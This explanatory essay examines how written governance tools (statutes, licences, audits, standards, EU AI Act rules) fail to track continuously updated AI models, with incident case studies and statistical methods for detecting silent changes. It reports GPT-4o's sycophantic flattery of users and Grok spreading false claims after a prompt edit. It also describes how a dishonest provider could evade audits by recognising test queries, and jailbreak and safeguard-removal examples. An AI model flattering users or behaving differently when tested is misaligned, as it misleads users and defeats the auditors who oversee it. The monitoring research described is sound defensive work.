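# Where statutes, licences, audits and standards fail to govern continuously updated AI models

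## What written rules assume and how deployed AI models change

Governments, professional bodies and companies govern artificial intelligence mostly through written documents such as statutes, licences, audit reports and technical standards. Each document describes something at a particular date, such as a product, a test result or a duty, and its wording stays the same until somebody revises it. But the company that trains or serves an AI model (the provider) can change the model while customers are using it, often under the same name. The organisation that builds the model into its own product or decisions (the deployer) can also change its own part of the system at any time.

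People disagree about how much this mismatch matters. Lawyers have applied old wording to new machines for centuries, and many changes to a model make no important difference. The answer depends largely on the document and what its writers assumed would stay constant.

### Four kinds of document

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It places a duty on a class of people, such as all employers, and both the duty and the definition of that class stay fixed. Drafters expect the statute to apply to things that do not yet exist, which is one reason they tend to choose general words.

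A licence is official permission. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the law on how US federal agencies work, defines the term broadly enough to include certificates, approvals, registrations and statutory exemptions. The authority that grants a licence has looked at a particular product, firm or person, on particular evidence, and the permission depends on both.

An auditor compares a system or a company's conduct with stated criteria and reports the result. The evidence comes from a particular period, so the report does not cover the following month, though readers may easily assume it does.

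A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to build, measure or manage something. Following it is usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. When a US agency incorporates an outside publication into a rule by reference, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the reference to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved. Later revisions are excluded, so if a committee corrects its standard, the law still requires the uncorrected edition until the agency acts. This limit is deliberate, and it prevents a private committee from changing the law by revising its standard.

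Aviation engineers are unusually explicit about how long an approval remains valid. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes the rules in DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft. A tool keeps its qualification automatically only if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment all stay identical. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the applicant must analyse which earlier results still hold and then requalify it. By contrast, Zietsman finds that AI governance documents, which here include company policies and deployers' written instructions to models, have no stated expiry date and so remain in force by default. Zietsman is promoting a checklist called PromptQ, and the sweeping claim that no AI instrument does better rests on the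 same programme's own survey, but the aviation rule is a useful comparison even if that claim is wrong.

### A hiring example, and the layers of a hosted model

An imaginary logistics firm receives several thousand job applications a year and rents a large language model from a provider over the internet. Its personnel staff have written instructions telling the model to score each application from one to ten against the job description, and recruiters read only those that score seven or more. In early June 2026 the firm hires an auditor, who runs test applications through the model, compares the scores of men and women and of different ethnic groups, finds no large gap and signs a report.

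Neither the employer nor the auditor has a copy of the model. They tested the served model, which is the system that responds when a program calls the model by name on a given date, including its filters, settings and infrastructure. Different parties control different layers of this system.

| Layer | Who can change it | How often it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers that the model learned in training | Provider | With each release; a provider may promise to freeze them for one name |
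| System prompt: standing instructions, here the scoring rules | Deployer; the provider in its own chat products | At any time, by editing text |
| Safety filters: separate checks that block or flag requests and answers | Provider; a deployer can add its own | At any time |
| Tools and memory: search, databases, stored notes such as past job descriptions | Deployer chooses them; the provider runs the built-in ones | At any time, sometimes in mid-session |
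| Routing: software that decides which model or machine handles a request | Provider; a deployer can build its own | Request by request |
| Serving infrastructure: hardware, image handling, the procedure for picking each next word | Provider or a cloud company | At any time, under the same name |
| User context: here the CV and covering letter | The applicant | Every request |

Providers promise most about the weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits to keeping the weights behind a model ID constant for the ID's lifetime and releasing any updated version under a new ID. It also lists parts of the surrounding system that can still change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the word-picking procedure in the table). Anthropic describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor but gives no measurements. It tells customers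 that if a previously stable ID behaves oddly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the release of two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026. Three days later, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. It kept the model names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Suppose the employer had been sending scanned CVs to GPT-6 Sol and the auditor had tested it on 24 September. By the next day, the audit figures would have described a system that read scans worse than the one in use, so even an improvement would have made them inaccurate.

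Other entries concern tools and memory. On 30 October OpenAI began letting developers replace the tools in a running session of its Agents API, a service for models that carry out long tasks. The same day, it turned on background compaction by default, so that the service condenses a long conversation while work continues. The new default slightly changed deployers' systems even if they did nothing that day.

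### Aliases and snapshots

A deployer chooses a model by writing its name in a program. Some names are snapshots, which are meant to stay with one model and traditionally include a date. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at newer models. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in its consumer product ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. If an employer had built its screening on that alias, the model would have changed four times since the June audit without any edit to the employer's code. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, but an employer can still use the alias.

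Model names are easy to misread. Anthropic used to offer aliases ending in "-latest", and it told developers that it typically moved them to a new snapshot within a week of release. Its later names have no date and look like aliases, but most are fixed snapshots. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, although claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias. A contract clause that required "a dated version of the model" would exclude claude-sonnet-4-6 for no good reason.

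Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice of six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get about two weeks, and OpenAI may retire any model sooner for safety or legal compliance. The GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 shuts down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months later, and OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement. Anthropic also retires models to free capacity for new ones, and urges customers in *Model deprecations* to test newer models well before the retirement date. An employer who pins a snapshot has a fairly stable model until it is retired, and before then someone has to decide whether any of the old audit's findings apply to the replacement.

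### The argument that written tools miss their purpose

The argument has four premises.

1. A written tool governs by describing a thing: a product, a procedure, a level of performance.
2. Approvals, and the evidence behind them, attach to one version of that thing.
3. Deployed models change between reviews in ways that matter.
4. No one is reliably obliged to notice such a change or to report it.

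People can therefore comply with a statute, licence, audit or standard without achieving its purpose. In the hiring case, the employer has a genuine audit report and has met all its requirements, but may still be rejecting women at a higher rate than the auditor found.

The premise that these tools govern by describing a thing fits licences and audits well but statutes rather badly. A law against sex discrimination in hiring, for example, is about how employers treat people and applies whichever model the employer rents. The premise about versions is easier to accept. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a study of how to assess AI for a registry of openly shared technology, treats a listing as a snapshot within a continuing relationship of accountability, because training data, fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and conditions of use all change after the assessment. *Frontier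 AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, calls the same problem the "shelf life" of an assessment.

The changelogs show that models change between reviews. A provider's one-line description is poor evidence of whether a change matters, so that has to be measured.

The premise about duties is the most open to dispute. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers frequently make both small and substantial changes without giving outside assessors early access, or publish information only once the change is live. But the EU's AI Act does impose duties on some systems. It classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, and *Update Opacity* (2026) lists the Act's requirements for such systems, including continuous risk management, technical documentation, logging and information for deployers. OpenAI also emails customers who are actively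 using a model before it retires that model, and it published the image fix. The premise therefore depends heavily on the word "reliably". The retirement email goes to the employer, but no comparable message goes to the applicants or to the auditor whose report covered the retired model. A duty to report everything would not be sensible either, and *Frontier AI Auditing* itself warns against excessive outside review of every change.

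### Law as a practice built on text

Many lawyers would reject the first step of the argument. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who led COHUBICOL, a European research project on what happens to law when computers process it, gives the fullest statement of their reasons in *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*. Hildebrandt argues that printed text reaches readers far from its author in time and space, so the author cannot step in to correct them. Readers must interpret the text and will disagree, so an independent court has to end the disagreement with a decision that also guides later cases. For Hildebrandt, the ambiguity of ordinary language lets law keep adjusting to new circumstances without a new text each time. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, adds that lawmakers give rules legal effect knowing that the wording of a rule cannot settle what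 it will mean in the future.

A legislature can also state a general duty and delegate the detail to an agency, which can amend its rules without waiting for a new statute. The Administrative Procedure Act defines "rule making" to include amending and repealing rules. On this view, a decades-old statute can govern a model released last week, and the objection that statutory text stays fixed overlooks how lawyers use it.

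This is largely convincing for statutes. A court could decide a discrimination claim against the logistics firm without the word "snapshot" appearing in the law. But courts interpret statutes only when somebody brings them a dispute, so Hildebrandt's account depends on people being able to contest decisions. An applicant whose score fell from seven to five after an update receives the same rejection letter as everyone else, so they have no reason to suspect a change and can hardly contest it.

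The defence also applies less widely than it may seem to. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity* classes norms that nobody can contest in a court of law as discipline, management or administration, not as legal norms. Voluntary standards, company policies and private audit reports often fall into these categories. Audit findings are also measurements. A judge can interpret a word such as "employer" broadly, but interpretation cannot make figures measured in June describe the model in November.

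### Four ways to fail

A written tool can fail in different ways that need different repairs, but critics often treat them as the same.

Sometimes a text no longer describes the model it was written about. The auditor's report on chat-latest was entirely accurate in June, but by late November that name refers to a different model. Better drafting helps in such cases. The auditor could have recorded the model snapshot, the system prompt and the dates of testing.

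Sometimes a rule remains in force after everyone can see that it is out of date, because the people responsible have not finished revising it. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released new general-purpose models on five dates. Suppose an agency had written a test method for screening software into a rule, and the committee behind the method then found that it did not suit the newer models. A new edition of the method would bind no one until the agency adopted it. More precise wording would not help and may well make the problem worse, since it goes out of date sooner.

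A duty can also exist and never be triggered. Under EU law, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a fresh assessment, so the duty depends on which changes count as substantial. A related question is when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations. The European Commission's guidelines use a threshold of one third of the computing power that went into the original training. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, cite an objection from the researchers Hacker and Holweg that some techniques change behaviour substantially with almost no computation. Examples are knowledge editing, which alters particular facts a model has stored, and activation steering, which pushes the model's internal signals in a chosen direction while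 it runs. The survey covers 48 techniques for altering a trained model, but Afdideh and colleagues say that a technique's place on the list does not decide whether using it calls for a new approval. When the employer rewrites the scoring instructions, this uses no training computation, so it could never reach a threshold of that kind, however many applicants it moved from a seven to a five.

Finally, it may be impossible to check compliance afterwards. Suppose the employer had pinned the August 2025 GPT-5 snapshot, and a rejected applicant sues in 2027. Any logs the employer kept will contain the CV, the score and the date. To learn whether the model would have scored the same CV higher under a man's name, an expert would have to run it again on the same served model, but OpenAI will have shut that snapshot down by then. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity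 to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team, and an employer facing a discrimination claim has no obvious reason to ask.

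## Changes that alter a deployed model's behaviour, and how they are detected

The best public evidence of how much a model's behaviour can change between reviews comes from the explanations providers publish when a change goes badly wrong. These accounts are a biased sample, because providers don't publish postmortems on updates that customers liked. They show that a change between reviews sometimes matters a great deal, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

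### Retraining

In the year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. One, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

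OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before release. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the pre-launch tests measured it, so nothing connected the rule to the decision to launch. OpenAI publishes system cards, which report on a model's tests and risks, only for big launches,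 and it had expected this update to be too subtle to announce. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### System prompts and settings

A provider can change a model's behaviour in minutes by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it is given. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, to dictate a response on a political topic. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that for several hours Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, and that users noticed. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit bypassed it, according to a company statement quoted by Neowin. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed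 an unauthorised edit for an incident in February. After the May incident, it began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could check them.

Eight weeks later Grok failed again. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code on the night of 7 July had restored a set of retired instructions. xAI then ran experiments to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces those lines, and some look harmless. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Anyone checking the published prompt would probably have missed the problem, because the old lines came in by another route.

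The closest case from 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes that spring's complaints to three changes:

- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, because the high setting sometimes made the screen appear frozen.
- A bug made the tool discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, when it should have done so once. Users found the tool forgetful and repetitive.
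- A new line in the system prompt limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The memory bug had passed human and automated code reviews. InfoQ (2026) attributes the failure to catch the three problems to differences between what Anthropic's staff and its customers were using. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public build. A message inside the product had explained one of the changes, the lower effort setting. None of the changes affected the API, so an auditor who tested the same models through it would not have detected them.

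### Infrastructure

In August 2025 the quality of some of Anthropic's models fell although the company had not retrained them. This is version drift, in which the model behind a name stays the same but the provider serves it differently. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. From 5 August a router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that accepted longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then reached a peak of 16% on 31 August, two days after a routine change in load balancing. A misconfiguration on one type of chip put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. New code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable word. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because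 they believed they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

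The frequency of the routing error depended on where a customer bought the model. At its peak, the error affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% on Google's. If the logistics firm had used Anthropic's own service while its auditor tested the same model through Google, the auditor would almost certainly have missed the error.

| Change | In effect | Who noticed |
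|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o retraining | 24 to 29 April 2025, about five days | Some testers before launch, then OpenAI from user feedback and its own monitoring |
| Grok prompt edit | 14 May 2025, several hours | Users |
| Grok's retired instructions | 7 to 8 July 2025, 16 hours | xAI, the next morning |
| Claude routing error | 5 August to 4 September 2025, 30 days | Users |
| Claude Code reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026, 34 days | Users |
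| Claude Code memory bug | 26 March to 10 April 2026, 15 days | Users |
| Claude Code length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026, four days | Anthropic, while investigating users' complaints |

Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but the differences in how long the faults lasted make sense. Grok's posts were public and offensive, so people noticed the fault at once. A slight decline in a programming assistant is hard to tell from an occasional run of poor answers, and Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. A fault in the hiring tool would probably last even longer, because recruiters do not read applications that score below seven and applicants never see their scores.

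### Routing to a different model

A provider can also serve a different model under the same name. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints (addresses at which one provider serves one model) for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026, the cloud company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model, and recorded this in its public changelog.

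Any customer who read the written record could have learned of this change. The redirect was deliberate, so there was no fault to reverse. But a program that called the old model's name would have kept running and received the new model's answers, to which test results for the old model would not have applied. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that similar swaps caused two of the other changes and name no cause for the remaining five.

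The behaviour behind an alias can also change substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the same alias twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

### The 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the best-known measurement of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran unedited and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

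Critics objected that some of the measured changes in GPT-4 were in format rather than ability, and the study's own data largely support this. The June snapshot wrapped its code in the marks that chat programs use to display code, and the testing site could not run the result. With the extra text removed, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. In the prime-number test, the June snapshot called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Half of the numbers were prime, so its 51% accuracy came from giving the same answer almost every time and reveals little about its arithmetic. The March snapshot had worked through the steps as the prompt asked, and the June one mostly skipped them.

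Format still matters to a deployer. If the employer's program expects a bare number and the model starts writing "Score: 7 out of 10", the program may reject or misread the answer, even if the model's judgement is good.

The study also compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI was offering at the same time. A deployer who had pinned the March snapshot would have seen none of these differences until OpenAI retired it, while a deployer using an alias would have seen them all at once when the alias moved to the June snapshot.

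Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. They also ran each version twice to see how much its answers varied by chance, a precaution that many later studies skipped. Answers differed between runs in 2.8% of cases for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance alone cannot account for the 27%.

### How an outsider detects a silent change

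A model usually picks its words partly at random, so one changed answer proves nothing. An outsider has to compare batches of answers.

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and fix every setting that the customer controls, such as temperature, which governs how random the choice of words is.
2. Send each prompt several times and store the answers.
3. Repeat this on a later date.
4. Compute one number for the distance between the two batches.
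5. Pool all the answers, deal them at random into two new batches and recompute the distance. Do this many times. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, report a change.

This is a two-sample test. Its significance level, here 5%, is the rate of false alarms when nothing has changed. Its power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size.

Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool tracks only whether an application scores seven or more, and counts that as a yes. If the yes-rates on the two dates are p₁ and p₂, the number of queries needed on each date is roughly

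n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 queries on each date, and a rise from 50% to 60% about 385. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the work. A discrimination audit needs more, because it tracks the gap between two groups. With yes-rates near 50%, detecting a five-point change in the gap between men and women takes about 3,100 applications from each sex on each date, although sending the same CV under a man's and a woman's name reduces that.

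The same arithmetic shows roughly how hard Anthropic's routing error was to detect from outside. If every misrouted request received a "no", an error affecting 0.8% of requests would lower a yes-rate of 50% to 49.6%, and detecting that drop would take about 245,000 queries on each date. An error affecting 16% of requests would lower the rate to 42%, and about 600 queries on each date would be enough to detect it.

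The formula assumes that the queries are independent, but often they are not. Anthropic's router tended to keep sending a conversation to the same wrong server. Sending ten CVs 156 times each would reveal a lot about those ten CVs but little about applicants in general. Kaplan asks most questions in six paraphrases and therefore treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit of analysis.

A yes-rate also misses changes in everything else the model writes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two batches of whole answers. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). It averages this count over pairs of answers within the first batch, adds the average for pairs within the second, and subtracts twice the average for pairs with one answer from each batch. If both batches came from the same model,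 the result should be close to zero.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It also usually detected further training, even when the new training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much less able to detect a small reduction in numerical precision. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

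### Testing repeatedly and cheaply

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single comparison, but someone who ran an independent test at that rate every day for a month would have about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm on an unchanged model. *Sequential* methods instead accumulate evidence over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the alarm as the first moment when a running statistic crosses a threshold. The tester sets this threshold to limit false alarms while still detecting changes quickly.

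*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects changes in a deployed model's behaviour by sending it 800 short requests per round. In trials, it detected a new model version, different serving software and a compressed model in the first round after each change. It took 18 rounds to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

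Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. They search for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the same word comes out every time. Hourly checks using five such prompts, with three answers to each, would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year. They found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first word was not visible.

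### Providers who substitute on purpose

These monitors work best when the provider is not trying to fool them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that bills for one model and covertly serves a cheaper one. It could evade detection by recognising test questions and answering them with the genuine model, or by using the substitute for only a fraction of requests. Chauvin's prompts are single tokens, which a dishonest provider could probably recognise. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make robustness to such evasion one of their three criteria for an audit, along with accuracy and using few queries.

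Honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures, default prompts and repetition penalties, which complicates detection. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to allow for this in *API-TAIL*. They run the genuine model themselves and measure how unlikely each returned answer is under it. They then adjust a single temperature for the whole batch, which accounts for most of the variation between honest providers, and count the answers that remain very unlikely.

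With 200 requests, Mei and colleagues' method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. They also adapted the tests of Gao and of Zhu to tolerate the same honest variation, and on short answers neither test caught any of the one-in-ten substitutions. But their own method caught at most 7% of cases when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's platform and giving long answers. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

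The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on GPT or Claude. They can only compare the deployed model's current answers with its earlier ones. If the logistics firm's auditor stored no answers in June, nobody can run that comparison in November.

### A change is not the same as a harm

This kind of test can show that something changed but not whether the change matters. In the Llama audit, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding benchmark. To learn whether an update affects hiring, the auditor has to repeat the hiring measurements.

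A result of "no change" needs similar care. Kaplan argues that testers should state how large a change they could have missed and which settings they used. He trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, making a growing share of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers showed no shift until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off they worsened steadily as the share grew. An audit at one reasoning setting may therefore reveal little about behaviour at another, which makes Anthropic's change of default effort relevant to audits as well as speed. But Kaplan tested one small model that he had altered on purpose, and even a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the effect, so a move from high to medium effort might not expose it.

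Many changes are repairs. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 directly answered 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Every rollback in the table above was also a change, and a monitor that had taken its baseline during the fault would have flagged the rollback.

Freezing everything would therefore preserve faults along with good behaviour. A contract that prohibited any change to the served model after 31 August 2025 would have kept Anthropic's routing error at its worst. Parasail could hardly have kept running its service on the machine that failed. An employer who had kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have avoided the broken code formatting, but would also have kept a version on which the jailbreak worked far more often than on the later one.

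## When an updated system still counts as the one that was approved

A model that is never updated keeps its faults, so a workable approval has to remain valid after at least some updates. Regulators, auditors and customers therefore need a rule for deciding whether an updated system is still the approved one. They can choose from at least four, and the same update can pass one and fail another.

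### Four tests of sameness

The simplest test is whether the weights are identical, which the provider can check quickly by comparing files. A pinned snapshot keeps the weights the same, but the test does not cover filters, prompts or anything else around the model.

A test of behaviour checks whether the updated model performs like the old one within some tolerance, so somebody has to choose a measure and a limit. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two measures. One scores each model on a few broad abilities and compares the scores. The other compares the models' answers question by question. Two models can match on abilities but fail different questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing abilities for general-purpose models. For the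 logistics firm's hiring tool, the answers matter more, because an applicant's score can drop from seven to five while the average stays the same. The study sets no limit because Pacchiardi and colleagues treat that choice as a matter of policy and law.

A test of intended purpose depends on what the system is for. If the employer switches to another company's model and still uses it to screen job applications, the purpose is the same even though every weight has changed.

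Finally, a system can be the same legal product, meaning that its old approval is still valid. This depends on the original paperwork as well as on the change. Two companies could make identical updates, and only the one that hadn't described the update in advance would need a new approval.

| Change to the hiring tool | Same weights? | Same behaviour? | Same purpose? | Same product under the EU AI Act? |
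|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider moves the model to new hardware | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Employer rewrites the scoring instructions | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Depends on the effect and on what the employer planned for |
| Provider replaces the model with a newer one | No | Probably not | Yes | Depends on the effect and on what the employer planned for |
| Employer starts using the tool to decide promotions | Yes | Yes, for the same input | No | Probably not |

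### The AI Act's answer

Under the EU AI Act, whether an updated system needs a new assessment depends mainly on its purpose and on what the provider documented beforehand. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check, before sale, that the system meets the legal requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. A change in the system's behaviour can affect compliance, because the requirements cover accuracy and robustness. After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment.

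In the hiring example, these duties would fall on the employer. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the Act because it gave the system a high-risk purpose, even though it did not train a model.

Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance, had them assessed and recorded them in the technical documentation. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar tool for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan.

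A new assessment may involve less work than it sounds. Schnurr cites the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the modification did not change.

None of this binds the employer yet. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 to allow time for the necessary technical standards (Mayer Brown, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classified by use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Authorities have therefore had no chance to enforce the definition, so its meaning must be inferred from the text.

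### What the text leaves open

The definition covers a change that affects compliance. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader and covers a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. If authorities follow the recital, much routine maintenance could require a new assessment. Schnurr wants guidance that excludes routine changes, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, and they would benefit from this exclusion. Excluding routine changes is still sensible, given how many of the changes in the previous section were repairs.

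The Act also does not specify how detailed the advance description must be, as Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The employer could write that it will retrain the tool every quarter on the last twelve months of applications, and that the gap between men's and women's pass rates on a named test will stay below three points. Or it could write that it may replace the model with any later version from the same supplier. Both describe a future change, but the second would cover almost any change. Schnurr observes that providers have a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess.

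Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to bound in advance how far a given amount of further training will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will find one soon. The provider could avoid having to predict the result of each update by promising a test and a limit, running the test after each update and withholding any version that fails. The employer's three-point gap works this way. It is unclear whether authorities will accept an update made under such a promise as a change "predetermined" by the provider.

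Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, in which Khan and Saeed find no direct equivalent of substantial modification. The official guidance on significant changes to devices covers only older certificates during a transition period. Otherwise, changes go through the manufacturer's quality system and the outside body that certifies the device. The same update from a hospital supplier could therefore count as minor under device law and substantial under the AI Act. In what they label as their own interpretation, Khan and Saeed propose running both assessments together and treating retraining as substantial whenever it alters clinically relevant performance figures in the technical documentation.

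### Modified general-purpose models and the one-third criterion

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the definition of substantial modification does not carry over to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, fill part of the gap. Mayer Brown dates them to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, because Schnurr was already citing the 2025 text in June 2026.

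The European Commission treats a model as the same model however the company that trained it changes it, before or after release. The model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and all the company's later changes are part of that lifecycle. The Commission reasons that developers constantly compress, merge and retrain models, so it is hard to say where one version ends and another begins.

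The company still has to keep the model's documentation up to date, and if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, it has to keep assessing that risk for as long as the model exists. Treating an updated model as the same model extends these duties, whereas treating an updated high-risk system as the same system preserves its approval. This is why people who argue about whether an update created a "new" model often mean different things.

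The Commission applies a different test to a company that modifies someone else's model. That company becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the Act's own threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² otherwise. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the threshold in the final text applies to these downstream companies but not to the original provider.

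The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model, so a single fixed number would have treated small and large models unequally. But the criterion can differ greatly from what users would notice. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, making the threshold 2 × 10²⁵. An outside company that used 10²⁴ operations to train the model to ignore its safeguards would reach a twentieth of the threshold. If the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to make the model much better at chemistry, it would still count as the same model.

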